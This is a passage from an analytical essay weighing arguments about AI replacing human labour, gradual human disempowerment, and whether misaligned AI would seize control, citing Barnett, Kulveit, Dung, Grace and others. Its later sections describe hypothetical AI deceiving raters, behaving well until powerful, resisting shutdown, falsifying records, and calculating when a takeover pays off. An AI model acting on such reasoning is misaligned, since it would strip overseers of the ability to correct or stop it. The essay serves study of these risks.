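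Restrepo also argues that workers as a group can't end up poorer than before. Any representative group of them could set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced in the past, so nobody could hire them for less than that. The argument concerns total wages, so it allows big losses for particular workers. People whose skill is the last barrier to automating some kind of work can earn a lot until AI learns it, and then their pay drops suddenly. The argument also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the zone had to compete with AI companies for land or electricity, its members might not be able to afford to produce what they did before.

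### A comparative-advantage example

Economists often answer fears of replacement with the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo used to explain trade between countries. A person has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other output by doing it than someone else would, even if the other is better at every task.

Suppose an hour of compute can produce either 100 reports or 10 care visits by a robot, while an hour of a person's time produces one report or one visit. AI is more productive at both, but it gives up ten reports for each visit it makes, while a person gives up only one. People therefore have a comparative advantage in care.

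A town has one hour of compute and ten hours of human work, enough for either AI or people to make the ten visits it needs. If AI makes the visits and people write reports, the town gets ten reports. If people make the visits and AI writes reports, it gets 100. The town is much better off having people make the visits, even though a robot makes them ten times as fast.

The same figures limit what people can earn. AI could make one visit in a tenth of an hour, so nobody who cares only about the visit will pay a person more for it than the price of a tenth of a compute-hour. A person can therefore earn at most $5 an hour if a compute-hour costs $50, and at most ten cents if it costs $1. People might earn even less if there are more of them than the town needs for visits, because some will have to compete with AI at writing reports. An hour of their work on reports is worth only a hundredth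 of a compute-hour, or one cent when compute costs $1.

A fall in the care worker's wage from $5 to ten cents an hour would matter less if all other prices fell as much. When compute drops from $50 to $1 an hour, the price of a report drops from 50 cents to one cent, so an hour's wage still buys ten reports. But the worker can no longer afford things whose prices haven't fallen with the price of compute. If food and rent cost $20 a day, eight hours of work would have paid $40 at the old wage and would pay only 80 cents at the new one.

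In practice, the jobs might disappear before pay fell that far. Employers have to train, insure and supervise people, and a care worker who costs 20 cents an hour to supervise is not worth hiring for work worth 10 cents an hour. A minimum wage of $10 would rule out the job even at the higher price of compute. People also remain the only ones doing the visits only while compute is scarce. If the town had so much compute that it ran out of useful reports to write, the spare compute would go into care, and AI would do every task that people do.

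Restrepo adds that Ricardo's principle does not require both sides to specialise completely. When one trading partner is much larger, it may produce both goods and set their relative price. In his model, the AI side of the economy eventually becomes the larger partner. Comparative advantage is therefore a good reason to expect that people will have some work while compute is scarce, but it does not guarantee them a living wage.

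### Wages below subsistence

Matthew Barnett makes this argument in more detail. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, considers AI that can do every human job, including physical ones, and asks what happens to the value of one more worker. He uses a standard formula for an economy's output:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

Here Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital and W is land, which can stand for any resource that investment cannot increase. The exponents a, b and c add up to 1. In a competitive market the wage equals the extra output from one more unit of labour, which is a × Y / L.

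AI that can replace people in every job acts like a huge increase in L. Suppose that a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1. If AI multiplies the supply of labour by ten while capital and land stay the same, wages fall by 60%. If capital also grows tenfold, they fall by only 21%. If labour and capital both grow a thousandfold, wages halve because the amount of land hasn't grown with them. Better technology could make up for this. In the last case, A would have to double to keep wages level.

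Barnett thinks technology may well keep up for many years, since AI can help with research. He also expects people to keep some jobs at first because others will be slow to trust AI with important decisions. But he doubts technology can keep up forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output from the same resources by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology approaches its limits, scarce land and energy will push wages down, as scarce farmland did before the Industrial Revolution.

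In those earlier centuries, if wages fell too low to live on, some workers died, labour became scarcer, and wages recovered. AI removes this lower limit on wages because an AI worker needs electricity but not food. If AI becomes more productive than people for the same energy, it could remain worth running at a wage too low to feed a person.

Barnett guessed that there was about a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence by 2045, and a two in three chance by 2125. These figures are his personal judgements, not results of the formula. His argument differs from Restrepo's mainly in what it assumes is scarce. Restrepo treats only compute and human skill as scarce, in which case wages as a whole can't fall below what workers could earn without AI. They can if AI and people also compete for land and energy, as Barnett assumes. In an extension of Korinek and Suh's model, a fixed resource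 likewise makes the outlook for wages worse. Since data centres use land and electricity, Barnett's assumption seems more realistic for the long run, though competition for land may not matter much until the AI economy is enormous.

People would not necessarily starve if wages fell too low to live on. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect full automation to make most people vastly better off even as wages collapse, because people also have other income, such as returns on investments. But people with no savings would depend on government payments or charity. Barnett also accepts that people might lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution. Whether they could prevent that depends partly on who holds power after AI replaces people.

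### Acemoglu's low estimate

Other economists expect the effects to be far smaller. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by no more than about 0.7% in total over ten years. He multiplied his estimates of the share of tasks that AI would affect (a little under 5%) and the average saving on those tasks (about 14%).

The writer Sebastian Mallaby questions this estimate in an interview quoted in Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41*. He suggests that Acemoglu may be too pessimistic, and that Acemoglu doesn't use AI tools and so has no feel for what they can do. This isn't a strong objection, because people can learn about AI from studies without using it, and even daily users can be wrong about how many tasks it will change.

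A better objection is that the result is low because the share of tasks is low. If AI affected half of all tasks and saved 50% on each, the same multiplication would give 25%. That would be only a rough guide, because the method works best for small changes and leaves out new products. Acemoglu estimated what AI would do within a decade, given what it could profitably do at the time. Anyone who grants the capability and cost premises already assumes that AI can do far more. His estimate is therefore a reason to doubt that those premises will be true soon, but it has little bearing on whether AI would replace people if they were.

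### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more direct reason to doubt that capable and cheap AI would replace people. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations and institutions change slowly. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect many people to move into jobs supervising AI, so that people keep control of what it does.

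Mallaby, who is much more impressed by the technology, agrees that adoption will take a while. He thinks AI is already very useful for writing code and is beginning to be useful in law and call centres, but that companies are not yet ready to redesign themselves around it and close whole departments. He also recalls the old predictions that driverless taxis would soon be everywhere. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* similarly argues that new ideas from AI scientists would still face barriers to implementation.

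The usual reply is that competition would speed up adoption. An insurance company with 10,000 employees may need 15 years to reorganise around AI, but a new company can use AI for its claims from the start. If the new company's costs are 30% lower, it can take the older company's customers before the reorganisation is finished. States face similar pressure, because a government that keeps AI out of its army or industries may fall behind a rival that does not.

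This reply is strongest where customers can switch easily and new companies can enter freely. It is weaker for hospitals, schools and courts, which make up a large part of a modern economy and rarely go out of business. It also assumes that AI can run the new company. The capability premise includes this, but current systems have not demonstrated it. Slow adoption would only delay replacement unless something stopped it. The delay could still be valuable, since it would give people time to notice and correct problems while they still could.

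### Material limits

Some sceptics object that intelligence alone can't produce much. According to the political scientist Francis Fukuyama's podcast for Persuasion, superintelligence is unlikely to bring explosive growth because growth requires many other inputs. Even if an AI system could design a bridge in a minute, somebody would still have to obtain the steel, the land and the permits.

The objection works well against the most extreme forecasts. The scenario *AI 2040*, a continuation of *AI 2027*, includes economic growth of 50% in 2032 and an average of 100% a year through 2037, with employment falling to 12%. An economy that doubles every year would have to build mines, power stations and factories far faster than any country has. Faster, Please! singles out this growth as the least believable part of the scenario, while accepting that very advanced AI may arrive soon.

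But replacement does not require fast growth. A company can replace its accountants with AI while selling only as much as before. Barnett argues that shortages of land and energy would eventually push human wages below subsistence. Material limits could therefore make an economic boom less likely and also leave workers worse off. They protect jobs only if AI runs short of something it needs, such as chips or electricity, and under the cost premise it can get enough to stay cheaper than people.

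### Law and liability

The law can also keep people in jobs that AI could do. A country might require a licensed doctor to approve every prescription, or a human judge to pass every sentence. Companies may prefer to have a person responsible for a decision if they can't tell how a court would treat an AI system's mistake. Barnett counts regulation among the reasons wages might stay high.

Rules that slow automation cost more as AI improves. Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation can bring workers large gains, but at the cost of a growing fraction of output. A country may accept losing 2% of its income to protect jobs, but if it loses half, voters, companies and its own army will press it to loosen the rules. If a neighbouring country has looser rules, work that can cross borders, such as accounting or software, may move there. Care homes and courtrooms can't move as easily, so the law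 will probably protect jobs in local services like these for longer.

Rules can also keep people in their jobs while AI does most of the work. If AI writes the prescriptions and a doctor has to approve 1,000 of them a day, the doctor has less than 30 seconds for each. Official statistics would still count the doctor as employed, but for the replacement step, it would be more accurate to say that AI had taken over most of the prescribing.

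### Preference for human service

People might want other people to do some jobs. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. If there are enough such jobs, human labour can stay scarce and wages can keep growing even after machines become able to do everything.

Restrepo doubts that the preference is so strong. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best human therapists, knows the patient perfectly, never gets tired and is available at any hour. He also asks whether parents would deny a sick child the best available medical care because it lacked a human touch. He argues that enough compute can make up for whatever AI lacks in humanity, although this might cost too much to be practical.

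His examples are of services that people buy for their results. Most parents of a sick child would accept a machine that made recovery more likely. In other services, the person is part of what the customer is paying for. Sports fans want to see a person win the marathon, not a motorcycle, and a believer may find confession meaningless without a priest. In such cases no amount of compute provides the same service, so the price of compute does not limit people's pay.

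Competition gives firms little reason to replace workers when customers prefer humans, since a company that replaced its marathon runners would lose its audience. It is harder to say how large a part of the economy such work could become. If AI made food, housing and medicine very cheap, people might spend most of their money on one another's company, performances and care. Human workers could then earn most of the income, provided that customers had money to spend. But AI might still run the farms, factories and power stations that everybody depended on, and that would matter more for the control step than how many people had jobs.

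### What adoption so far can show

The labour market studies described earlier have so far found less demand for some freelance work but no clear effect on overall employment. One would expect replacement in a few occupations early on if the replacement step is true, but also if AI remains a useful tool that changes some jobs and leaves most alone.

Different measures would also capture different parts of the process. A survey of how many firms use AI counts a company that drafts emails with a chatbot the same as one that has replaced its accounts department with AI. Measures of individual tasks can show that employees work faster, but the company may not sell more if another stage of the work is the bottleneck. Employment figures relate more directly to the replacement step, but hiring also falls during recessions, and a firm that stops recruiting junior staff may be using AI or only expecting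 to.

AI cannot yet do most work, so current economic data can't directly show what would happen if it could. The most useful evidence would come from occupations where AI is already good enough and cheaper than people. If employers there kept hiring people for years at rising pay, that would count against the replacement step, unless the remaining human tasks were bottlenecks that AI was about to remove. A rapid fall in employment in those occupations, even at companies that had once been slow to change, would make the case for the step much stronger.

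## Whether people lose control once AI does most of the work

People could stay in charge of AI even if it did most of the work, just as a landlord who has never mended a tap can still decide who lives in her flats. The control step therefore needs a reason why people who no longer do the work would also become unable to direct, correct or stop the systems that do it. One possible reason is that AI systems with aims of their own might seize power, but several authors argue that people could lose control even if no AI system tried to take it.

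### An economy that needs nothing from people

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, consider a future in which AI systems have gradually replaced human workers and non-human entities carry out most trade and consumption. They call this bleak but "not yet a global threat to human survival." The threat develops as companies with no human staff or managers, perhaps founded by idealists who want more transparent finance or supply chains, spread into mining, oil drilling and forestry. If some group of these companies could sustain and expand an economy entirely without people, humanity would lose its "trade leverage" over them.

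Human miners can put pressure on a mine by going on strike. Suppose instead that the mine uses robots from an automated factory, which gets its steel from an automated mill, which gets its ore from the mine. Nobody can then change what the mine does by refusing to work for it or sell to it. Critch and Krueger think people might become unable to stop such an economy, although no single person or institution would have been responsible for creating it.

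This requires more than the replacement step provides. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers still receive nine tenths of all income when machines do 80% of the tasks, because the economy can't do without the remaining tasks. They would have a lot to bargain with. If only a few hundred engineers could repair the machines that make chips, those engineers would have a lot of leverage, though everybody else might have none. People as a whole lose their leverage only when AI can do every task the machine economy needs, including the physical ones.

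### Pressure to delegate

Competition could push people towards that point even if most would rather stop earlier. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, compares a company that refuses to adopt AI with a clothing company that keeps its manual looms after its rivals have bought industrial ones. Like *Superintelligence Strategy*, it predicts that people will depend more and more on AI as they lose the skills to do the work themselves.

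*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* also tells a story in which military leaders want to keep a person involved in every major decision and would prefer all countries to automate less. But each country fears a surprise attack that its own officers would be too slow to answer, so one after another they let AI systems order retaliation. A false alarm then starts a war that ends before anyone understands how it began. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang add that a government could not easily reverse a decision to automate in this way, because an army that gave up its AI would be outmatched.

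Hendrycks and colleagues also describe this as natural selection. AI systems differ, developers copy the successful ones, and some spread faster than others. A system that never breaks the law has fewer options than one that only avoids getting caught, so companies that use the second kind may win more business, even if no AI system intends this. But if inspectors catch most offences and the fines are large, the law-abiding system will be more profitable, so selection favours dangerous systems only where the authorities are weak or easy to deceive.

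*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models an economy in which no company can afford to hold back from automating, even if all of them lose by it. In an example with invented figures, ten companies sell to the same workers. Replacing one worker with AI saves a company $20,000 a year, but that worker then has less to spend, which lowers each company's profit by $3,000. A company that replaces a worker is still $17,000 better off, so all ten do it, and each ends up $10,000 worse off because it has saved $20,000 and lost $30,000.

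Falling profits during mass layoffs would be the sign of such a trap, because ordinary models of cost-saving technology do not predict that combination. As a remedy, the paper discusses taxing automation until each company bears the cost it imposes on the others. A government that can still pass and enforce that tax has not lost control, so the control step requires something that stops governments from correcting the trap, as well as competition among companies.

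### The six claims of *Gradual Disempowerment*

Kulveit and colleagues give the most developed account of how that might happen. Their argument consists of six claims:

1. Economies, states and other large social systems currently produce outcomes that broadly satisfy people, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems serving human interests in two ways. They do it explicitly, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems need human labour and thought.
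3. If the systems come to need less human labour and thought, both kinds of influence will weaken, and what the systems produce may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they go wrong together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, which would be an existential catastrophe.

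The claim about implicit influence is the most original. It is also the hardest to test, because no society has ever run without human labour. The claim implies that some of the power people attribute to their votes comes from the need for their labour.

Companies need people as workers and as customers. Workers can strike, leave, or tell a newspaper what their employer is hiding. Customers can buy from someone else, but once wages disappear, many of them will have less to spend, and companies will produce more for whoever still has money, including other companies. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that people could start losing control well before AI replaces anyone. People working without AI will first have to compete with people who use AI assistants. If the assistants distort their users' judgement but still let them work faster and at lower cost,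 work that reflects nobody's considered values will win in the market.

States need taxes, labour, soldiers and some consent from their people. A government that gets 70% of its revenue from taxing workers can't ignore a general strike for long, but it could if that share were 5% and AI companies paid most of the rest. Rulers have also depended on soldiers and police to put down revolts, and some have fallen because their troops refused to shoot, which an automated force would do only if somebody had designed it to.

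Culture has depended on people in a less obvious way, because groups whose beliefs stopped them from working, feeding themselves or raising children tended to lose ground to other groups. AI could keep producing and spreading such ideas even if their followers fared badly. *Memetic Capture* (2026) calls culture the entry point for the whole process, because that is where people form the values they later use to govern the economy and the state. As evidence, it claims that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised political debate and shifted elections. It supports this strong claim with only one work, from 2014, and researchers would have to separate the effect of the algorithms from everything else that changed in politics over the same years.

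### When one remedy depends on another

People usually correct a failure in one part of society by using another part. Suppose AI companies buy so much electricity that household bills triple. Voters could elect a government that limits the companies' share. But if those companies pay most of the country's taxes, the limit would leave the government unable to pay for hospitals and pensions. Unions could once have gone on strike to demand the limit, but nobody needs their members' work anymore. Journalists could still campaign for it. But if most people get their news through assistants made by the same companies, few may hear of the campaign, and those who do may hear mainly that the limit would take money from hospitals.

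None of these obstacles would be decisive alone. A government with other sources of revenue could impose the limit, and a well-informed public could insist on it. The argument is that AI might weaken all of these remedies in the same decade, so that none would work well enough to repair the others.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback that makes things worse. People who lose their jobs or influence resist. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects larger conflicts as AI spreads, especially because many of the people it displaces will be skilled professionals who know how to organise. He also doubts that the process would be global. The European Union has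 strong protections for workers, China's government controls its companies closely, and neither is likely to follow the same path as the United States.

Resistance could well change the outcome, but the examples also support part of the argument he is criticising. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect. The screenwriters had power because the studios needed scripts, and a strike by people whose work nobody needs would put no pressure on anyone. Resistance is therefore most promising while AI still relies on people, and the outcome may depend on whether enough of them see the danger during that period. Differences between countries are a stronger objection to the claim that *all* of humanity would lose control. Even so, a country that kept people in charge despite serious disadvantages would have to protect itself from neighbours that did not.

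### Owners, voters and pensioners

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that people would still own the machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If they do earn wages, competition among copies may push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that at more than 50%. People would also have most of the money to spend on culture, so AI producers would have to make what people liked. Ownership might be extremely unequal, but that would concentrate power in some people's hands rather than disempower everyone.

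*Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) contains a possible reply. It argues that passing profits to people would be unstable among competing automated companies, because it takes resources away from growth. Suppose people own 99% of the world's capital, automated companies with no human owners hold the other 1%, and all capital earns 10% a year. The ownerless companies reinvest everything, while people spend four percentage points of their return and reinvest the rest. The ownerless companies would own half of all capital after about 124 years. If people spent eight points instead, it would take about 61 years.

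But the law would first have to allow companies that nobody owns, and a 40% tax on their profits would cut their growth to 6% a year and hold their share at 1%. The ownership objection, like the remedy for the layoff trap, therefore depends on the state continuing to act for people. Many owners are voters, officials or donors, so the state has a reason to protect them that it might not have for people with neither jobs nor property.

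People can also own something without controlling it. In the online discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, one co-author said he knows very little about what the companies he holds shares in are doing, and that many chief executives don't understand most of what happens in their own firms. The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger answered that shareholders still do well, that companies mostly serve their interests, and that people are happy to buy shares in firms they know little about. This is true today, when courts, auditors and journalists help keep managers from misusing shareholders' money. It would still be true in an AI economy if those checks worked on AI managers.

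Pensioners are a useful comparison because they have influence without working. They vote, they own houses and shares, and in many countries governments hesitate to cut their pensions. But they live among workers who expect to grow old, who often have parents to worry about, and whose labour the state needs. If AI did all the work, there would be no such workers. The comparison supports the view that one part of a society can keep its rights after it stops being useful, but it is weaker evidence that a whole society would.

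### Cowen's criticism

The economist Tyler Cowen called the paper one of the smarter arguments he had seen but was far from convinced. In *Gradual Empowerment?*, a post on Marginal Revolution, he asks when humans were ever in control. He argues that a single person has always had almost no bargaining power against a united society, but societies rarely collude to exploit a law-abiding individual. He sees no reason to expect AI systems to collude against people either, least of all American systems with Chinese ones. He also expects ownership of AI to be widespread, since people were already copying the Chinese model DeepSeek for very little money.

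Cowen is right that nobody has ever steered civilisation as a whole, though "loss of control" can suggest that someone did. The control step doesn't need that assumption. People have been able to stop particular harms, for example by banning a pesticide or voting out a government, and losing that ability would be a real change.

His point about collusion counts against scenarios in which AI systems act together, but the economic argument does not involve collusion. Landlords don't have to collude to shut out a tenant who can't pay the rent, because each of them will let the flat to somebody who can. Widespread ownership would prevent a monopoly, but it could also strengthen the competition that pushes companies and armies to delegate to AI. Widespread ownership would help more if it left ordinary people with enough wealth to matter as customers, donors and taxpayers.

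### If everyone had a loyal AI

Ryan Greenblatt, also an AI safety researcher, doubts that this kind of failure is plausible if developers can make each AI system do what its designers intend, at little extra cost. An owner with a loyal and very capable adviser could ask whether she was about to lose control of her company and what to do about it. Greenblatt worries about small groups using AI to seize power, but regards that as a separate danger with different remedies.

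Roger reaches a similar conclusion. He agrees that society serves people partly because it needs their labour and that losing this need is a real problem, but he thinks it would not disempower everyone if three conditions held. AI systems must not tell serious lies or tamper with measurements, they must not receive strong property rights before people can trust them, and there must be no world war so desperate that governments risk everything to win. He thinks the failure of any one condition would be catastrophic in many ways, so it makes more sense to work on the conditions directly.

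The author who took part in the discussion accepted much of this but did not think it solved the problem, because much harm comes from ruthless competition without any outright lying. If a chief executive discovers that her company and all its rivals are doing something harmful, closing a department won't end the harm. He expected the condition about AI rights to fail first, in practice if not in law, because companies that let AI make decisions without waiting for approval would do better.

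Another participant pointed out that an adviser who faithfully serves someone's wishes may not make that person wiser. If a minister does not want to hear that his policy is failing, an AI system that respects his wishes will avoid the subject. Even excellent advice may not help when people are in conflict. An honest adviser to each of two governments in an arms race might warn that disarming alone would be dangerous, and both advisers would be right. They could also draft a treaty and find ways to check that both sides keep it. Nobody knows whether better advice for everyone would make such conflicts easier or harder to settle.

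*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is optimistic partly because only a few people would have to cooperate. A few dozen politicians and executives might control the leading AI companies and the governments behind them. They would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, and they would want to keep their power. They seem unlikely to let competition take it from them if truthful AI advisers were warning them. The essay's guess is that, if developers solve alignment, everybody losing power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. That ratio is a personal judgement, and the author calls the essay very rough notes.

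Roger also asked for a concrete story of how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and why no politician would win an election by pointing out that people were starving while the economy built monuments to AI. The essay tries to give one. About 20 companies develop leading AI systems in several rival blocs, and hundreds more adapt them for customers. Systems that sometimes pursue worthless projects of their own give their users an advantage over other people. Users come to believe that these projects are harmless, or that AI deserves its share, because these beliefs justify what they are doing. They choose assistants that flatter them and play down the danger. Those who insist on truthful AI launch fewer companies, and their share of wealth shrinks.

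Each part of the story has some precedent in how people already treat convenient products and unwelcome news. But the story does not refute Greenblatt's view, because its AI systems are mildly misaligned from the start. It also requires the misalignment to last. Millions of capable AI systems working on alignment for years might well fix it, unless they were sabotaging the work. In that case, the danger would come from AI systems that seek power.

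### States that live on oil

Some governments already get most of their income from something other than their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and the usual examples depend on oil revenue. According to the "resource curse" hypothesis, such countries tend to have less democracy and weaker civil liberties because their rulers do not depend on taxpayers. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes how Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply this idea to automation, calling it the "intelligence curse".

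*Position* (2026), which supports taxing AI use, argues that governments would lose their reason to look after citizens if most of their revenue came from AI capital instead of workers, and concludes that they should pass the tax before that happens. The tax could replace people's lost income, but it would also make the government depend on AI companies for revenue, much as a rentier state depends on its oil fields. Citizens would receive the money but have no leverage over whoever paid it out.

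The evidence is mixed. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) notes that monarchs or a few state-backed oligarchs often control mineral-rich economies, which typically have wide gaps in wealth and poor records of democratic freedom. It gives Norway as a counterexample, a democracy that invests its oil profits in a public fund, which plausibly benefits most of its citizens.

Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, so oil money may do more to protect bad governments than to corrupt good ones. If so, countries with strong institutions would be at less risk from AI revenue. But most Norwegian adults have jobs and pay taxes, so Norway doesn't show what happens when people's work is unnecessary. The pattern among the other oil-rich countries also doesn't prove that oil caused their lack of democracy, because many of them had authoritarian rulers or weak institutions before the oil money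 arrived.

The small Gulf states only partly fit the theory. Their citizens have little say in who governs them, as the theory predicts. But in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up the great majority of residents and do most of the work, yet have far fewer rights than citizens. If power simply followed labour, the foreigners would have more rights than the citizens. Citizens have kept their privileges through law, family ties and their rulers' need for loyal supporters, though the rulers grant these privileges and could reduce them.

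Somebody is always in control of a rentier state, because even a ruler who is free to ignore the public gives orders that people carry out. The comparison therefore supports the fear that most people would lose political power if states no longer needed their work, but it offers no example of a country where everyone, including the rulers, lost control.

### The missing premise

People who become economically irrelevant lose control only if their formal powers also stop working. Owners would still have the right to sell or close a company, voters to replace a government, and officers to give orders. These powers would all fail only if the AI systems that carry out decisions no longer did what the people giving the orders intended, or if the people who could give the right orders couldn't agree to give them. The argument for a loss of control therefore needs the extra premise that these powers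 would fail, and evidence about wages and jobs does not establish it.

The premise can also be true of most people but not everyone. Suppose someone thinks that, if AI does most of the work, there is a 50% chance that a small elite ends up with all the power and a 10% chance that nobody keeps any. The control step then has a probability of 60% if it means that most people lose control, but only 10% if it means that all of humanity does. One participant in the discussion put the chance of "something in the ballpark of" gradual disempowerment at about 40%, but that figure included extreme concentration of power and the loss of democracy, so it can't be used as the probability that all of humanity loses control. The extinction step has to use the same meaning as the control step, because a small group with firm control of AI would have an obvious reason to keep at least itself alive.

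People can hand over decisions without losing control. A patient under anaesthetic leaves every decision to the surgeon, and is better able to get what she wants as a result. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes this point about AI, and argues that it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to aligned systems that make them better than people do. This seems right as long as people can take the decisions back.

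### Irreversible, or only costly to reverse

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) holds that people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. It adds that dependence need not lead to this. People depend completely on farms and power stations but can still change who runs them.

A gradual loss of control gives people time to see what is happening, and their reasons to act grow stronger as things get worse. They could also use AI to help them, unless the systems were badly misaligned. But the cost of giving up AI may rise every year. Suppose it would cost a country 2% of its income this year, 10% in ten years and 60% in thirty. Each year, voters might think it sensible to wait because nothing terrible had happened yet, until the cost was unbearable. By then the country might have no surgeons, engineers or tax inspectors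 who could do the work without AI.

That would rule out switching everything off at once, but it wouldn't rule out returning the work to people gradually. A country could keep its AI systems running for 20 years while it trained people to replace them, starting with the courts and the army. This would be expensive, and a country that did it alone would fall behind its rivals, so several powerful states might have to act together. Such states have cooperated successfully on some dangers, such as the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, but have done much less well on climate change.

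The losses in the economic argument therefore seem hard to reverse, perhaps so hard that nobody would manage it for a very long time. They would be strictly irreversible only if something defeated every attempt to reverse them. A small elite with an automated army might defeat everyone else's attempts. For all of humanity to lose control permanently, the AI systems would probably have to prevent people from regaining it, either by resisting or by continuing to follow old instructions that nobody could change any more.

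## Whether AI systems would act against human interests

Whether AI systems would resist people who tried to regain control depends on what goals the systems pursue, so this version of the control step assumes that the systems are misaligned.

### What economic replacement adds

A misaligned system that just answers questions can do only limited harm, because somebody has to act on its answers. If the same system runs a port, it can open the gates and pay the bills itself. AI systems that replaced people in the economy would have access to money, machinery and records, and could use them without waiting for approval.

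Replacing officials with AI would put many copies of one system in important posts. Suppose a country employs 10,000 tax inspectors, and 100 of them would falsify records if they thought they could get away with it. The other 9,900 might notice and report them. If copies of one AI system with the same fault replaced all the inspectors, all 10,000 would have it, and no honest inspector would be left to report them. On the other hand, an auditor who finds the fault in one copy has probably found it in every copy, and the developer may be able to correct them all in a day.

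AI systems might not gain power just by doing work. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that people gain influence partly through wages, legal rights and other people's trust, and that AI systems may have none of these. For example, an AI system that manages a pension fund does not own the money. It could still misuse the money, but only until somebody noticed and stepped in.

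Grace adds that the danger depends on how much of the world's thinking AI systems do and how much of that thinking serves their own goals. If the replacement step is true, AI systems will do most of the world's thinking, but that doesn't establish whether they would use any of it against people.

### Dung's chain of premises

Leong (2024), in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, opened an online discussion of a paper in which the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that they would. Dung's argument has five premises:

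1. By 2100, people will be able to build AI that is capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
2. If they are able to build such AI by then, they will build it.
3. If they build it, at least some of it will be misaligned.
4. If some of it is misaligned, some of it will try to disempower humanity.
5. If it tries, it will succeed by 2100.

The first premise is more demanding than it looks, because Dung uses "capable" to mean that the AI would succeed if it tried, as a grandmaster is capable of beating a beginner at chess. This makes the fifth premise true almost by definition, but anyone who thinks people could contain a hostile AI has to reject the first. The superforecasters who answered Carlsmith's questions would probably reject it, since they expected powerful AI to arrive but gave it little chance of disempowering humanity. Dung supports the premise by citing the progress of language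 models and the time available, since more years remain until 2100 than have passed since AI research began in 1956.

He bases the second premise on commercial and military incentives and on the spread of know-how. As computing power gets cheaper and methods become public, more companies and states will be able to build such AI, and only one of them has to do it. He thinks a ban would be harder to enforce than limits on nuclear weapons, because nuclear weapons require large, visible projects and add little to economic growth.

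For the third premise, Dung counts an AI system as aligned if it tries to do what its designers want. This definition leaves out the interests of everyone else, so an AI that helped its designers oppress other people would count as aligned. He thinks designers will often fail to meet even this standard. They may specify the wrong goal, or the system may behave well in training but pursue something else in unfamiliar situations. Developers usually correct such faults by trial and error, but they might not get a second attempt if the AI could disempower humanity. A misaligned system would also have a reason to behave well until it was powerful enough that it no longer needed to.

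Matthew Barnett disagreed with much of this in the discussion. He argued that how capable an AI must be to take over the world depends on how capable everyone else is. A gun gives its owner little power where everybody has one, and a very intelligent AI would have little advantage in a world full of other intelligent systems that had reasons to stop it. If he is right, having many developers makes it more likely that one will release a misaligned system, but less likely that this system could overpower everyone else.

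Dung replied that either every new system would then have to be safe or existing systems would have to stop the unsafe ones, and he doubted that this was very safe either. The outcome would also depend on whether attack was easier than defence. Barnett's point is weaker if most of the other systems are copies of the same model as the unsafe one, because they may have the same fault.

Barnett also thought that language models had made the third premise less plausible. AI can learn what people care about from human data, so nobody has to write it all down, and GPT-4 usually did what its users meant. Dung answered that the question is whether an intelligent AI would adopt human values as its own goals, and that nobody had doubted it could *understand* them. A system that gets good ratings by following instructions might get even better ones by deceiving its raters, once it was able to.

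Barnett hopes that each generation of aligned AI will help people align the next. If each of 20 generations had a 98% chance of helping well enough, the chance that all 20 would succeed would be about 67%. A failure would not have to be fatal, because Barnett expects the AI advisers to warn people when the method is reaching its limits. But people would need to be able to trust the warning and stop in time.

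### Why different goals could lead to the same means

Dung's fourth premise depends on instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would have reasons to pursue some of the same means, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. Suppose an AI system runs a city's waterworks and its only goal is the purest possible water. A bigger budget would let it buy better filters. It couldn't purify anything if somebody switched it off, and it would get purer water if the mayor couldn't overrule it to save money. Money, continued operation and freedom from interference would also help it if its only goal were to sell as many garden chairs as possible.

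The system would not necessarily try to take over the city. Suppose it expects to achieve 80% of its goal by working with the council. A successful takeover would achieve 100%, and a failed one would achieve nothing because the council would switch the system off. An attempt would be worthwhile only if the chance of success was above 80%. If cooperation achieved only 5% of the goal, a chance of success just above 5% would be enough.

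Grace makes a similar point about human goals. Ruling the universe might help someone find romance, but it would take so much effort that nobody considers it. She accepts that taking over would be easier for AI than for her, but asks whether it would be so much easier that it became the best way to pursue most goals. Dung's definition of "capable" avoids much of this difficulty. An AI that knew its takeover would succeed would pass the test in the waterworks example, unless the takeover destroyed much of what it wanted.

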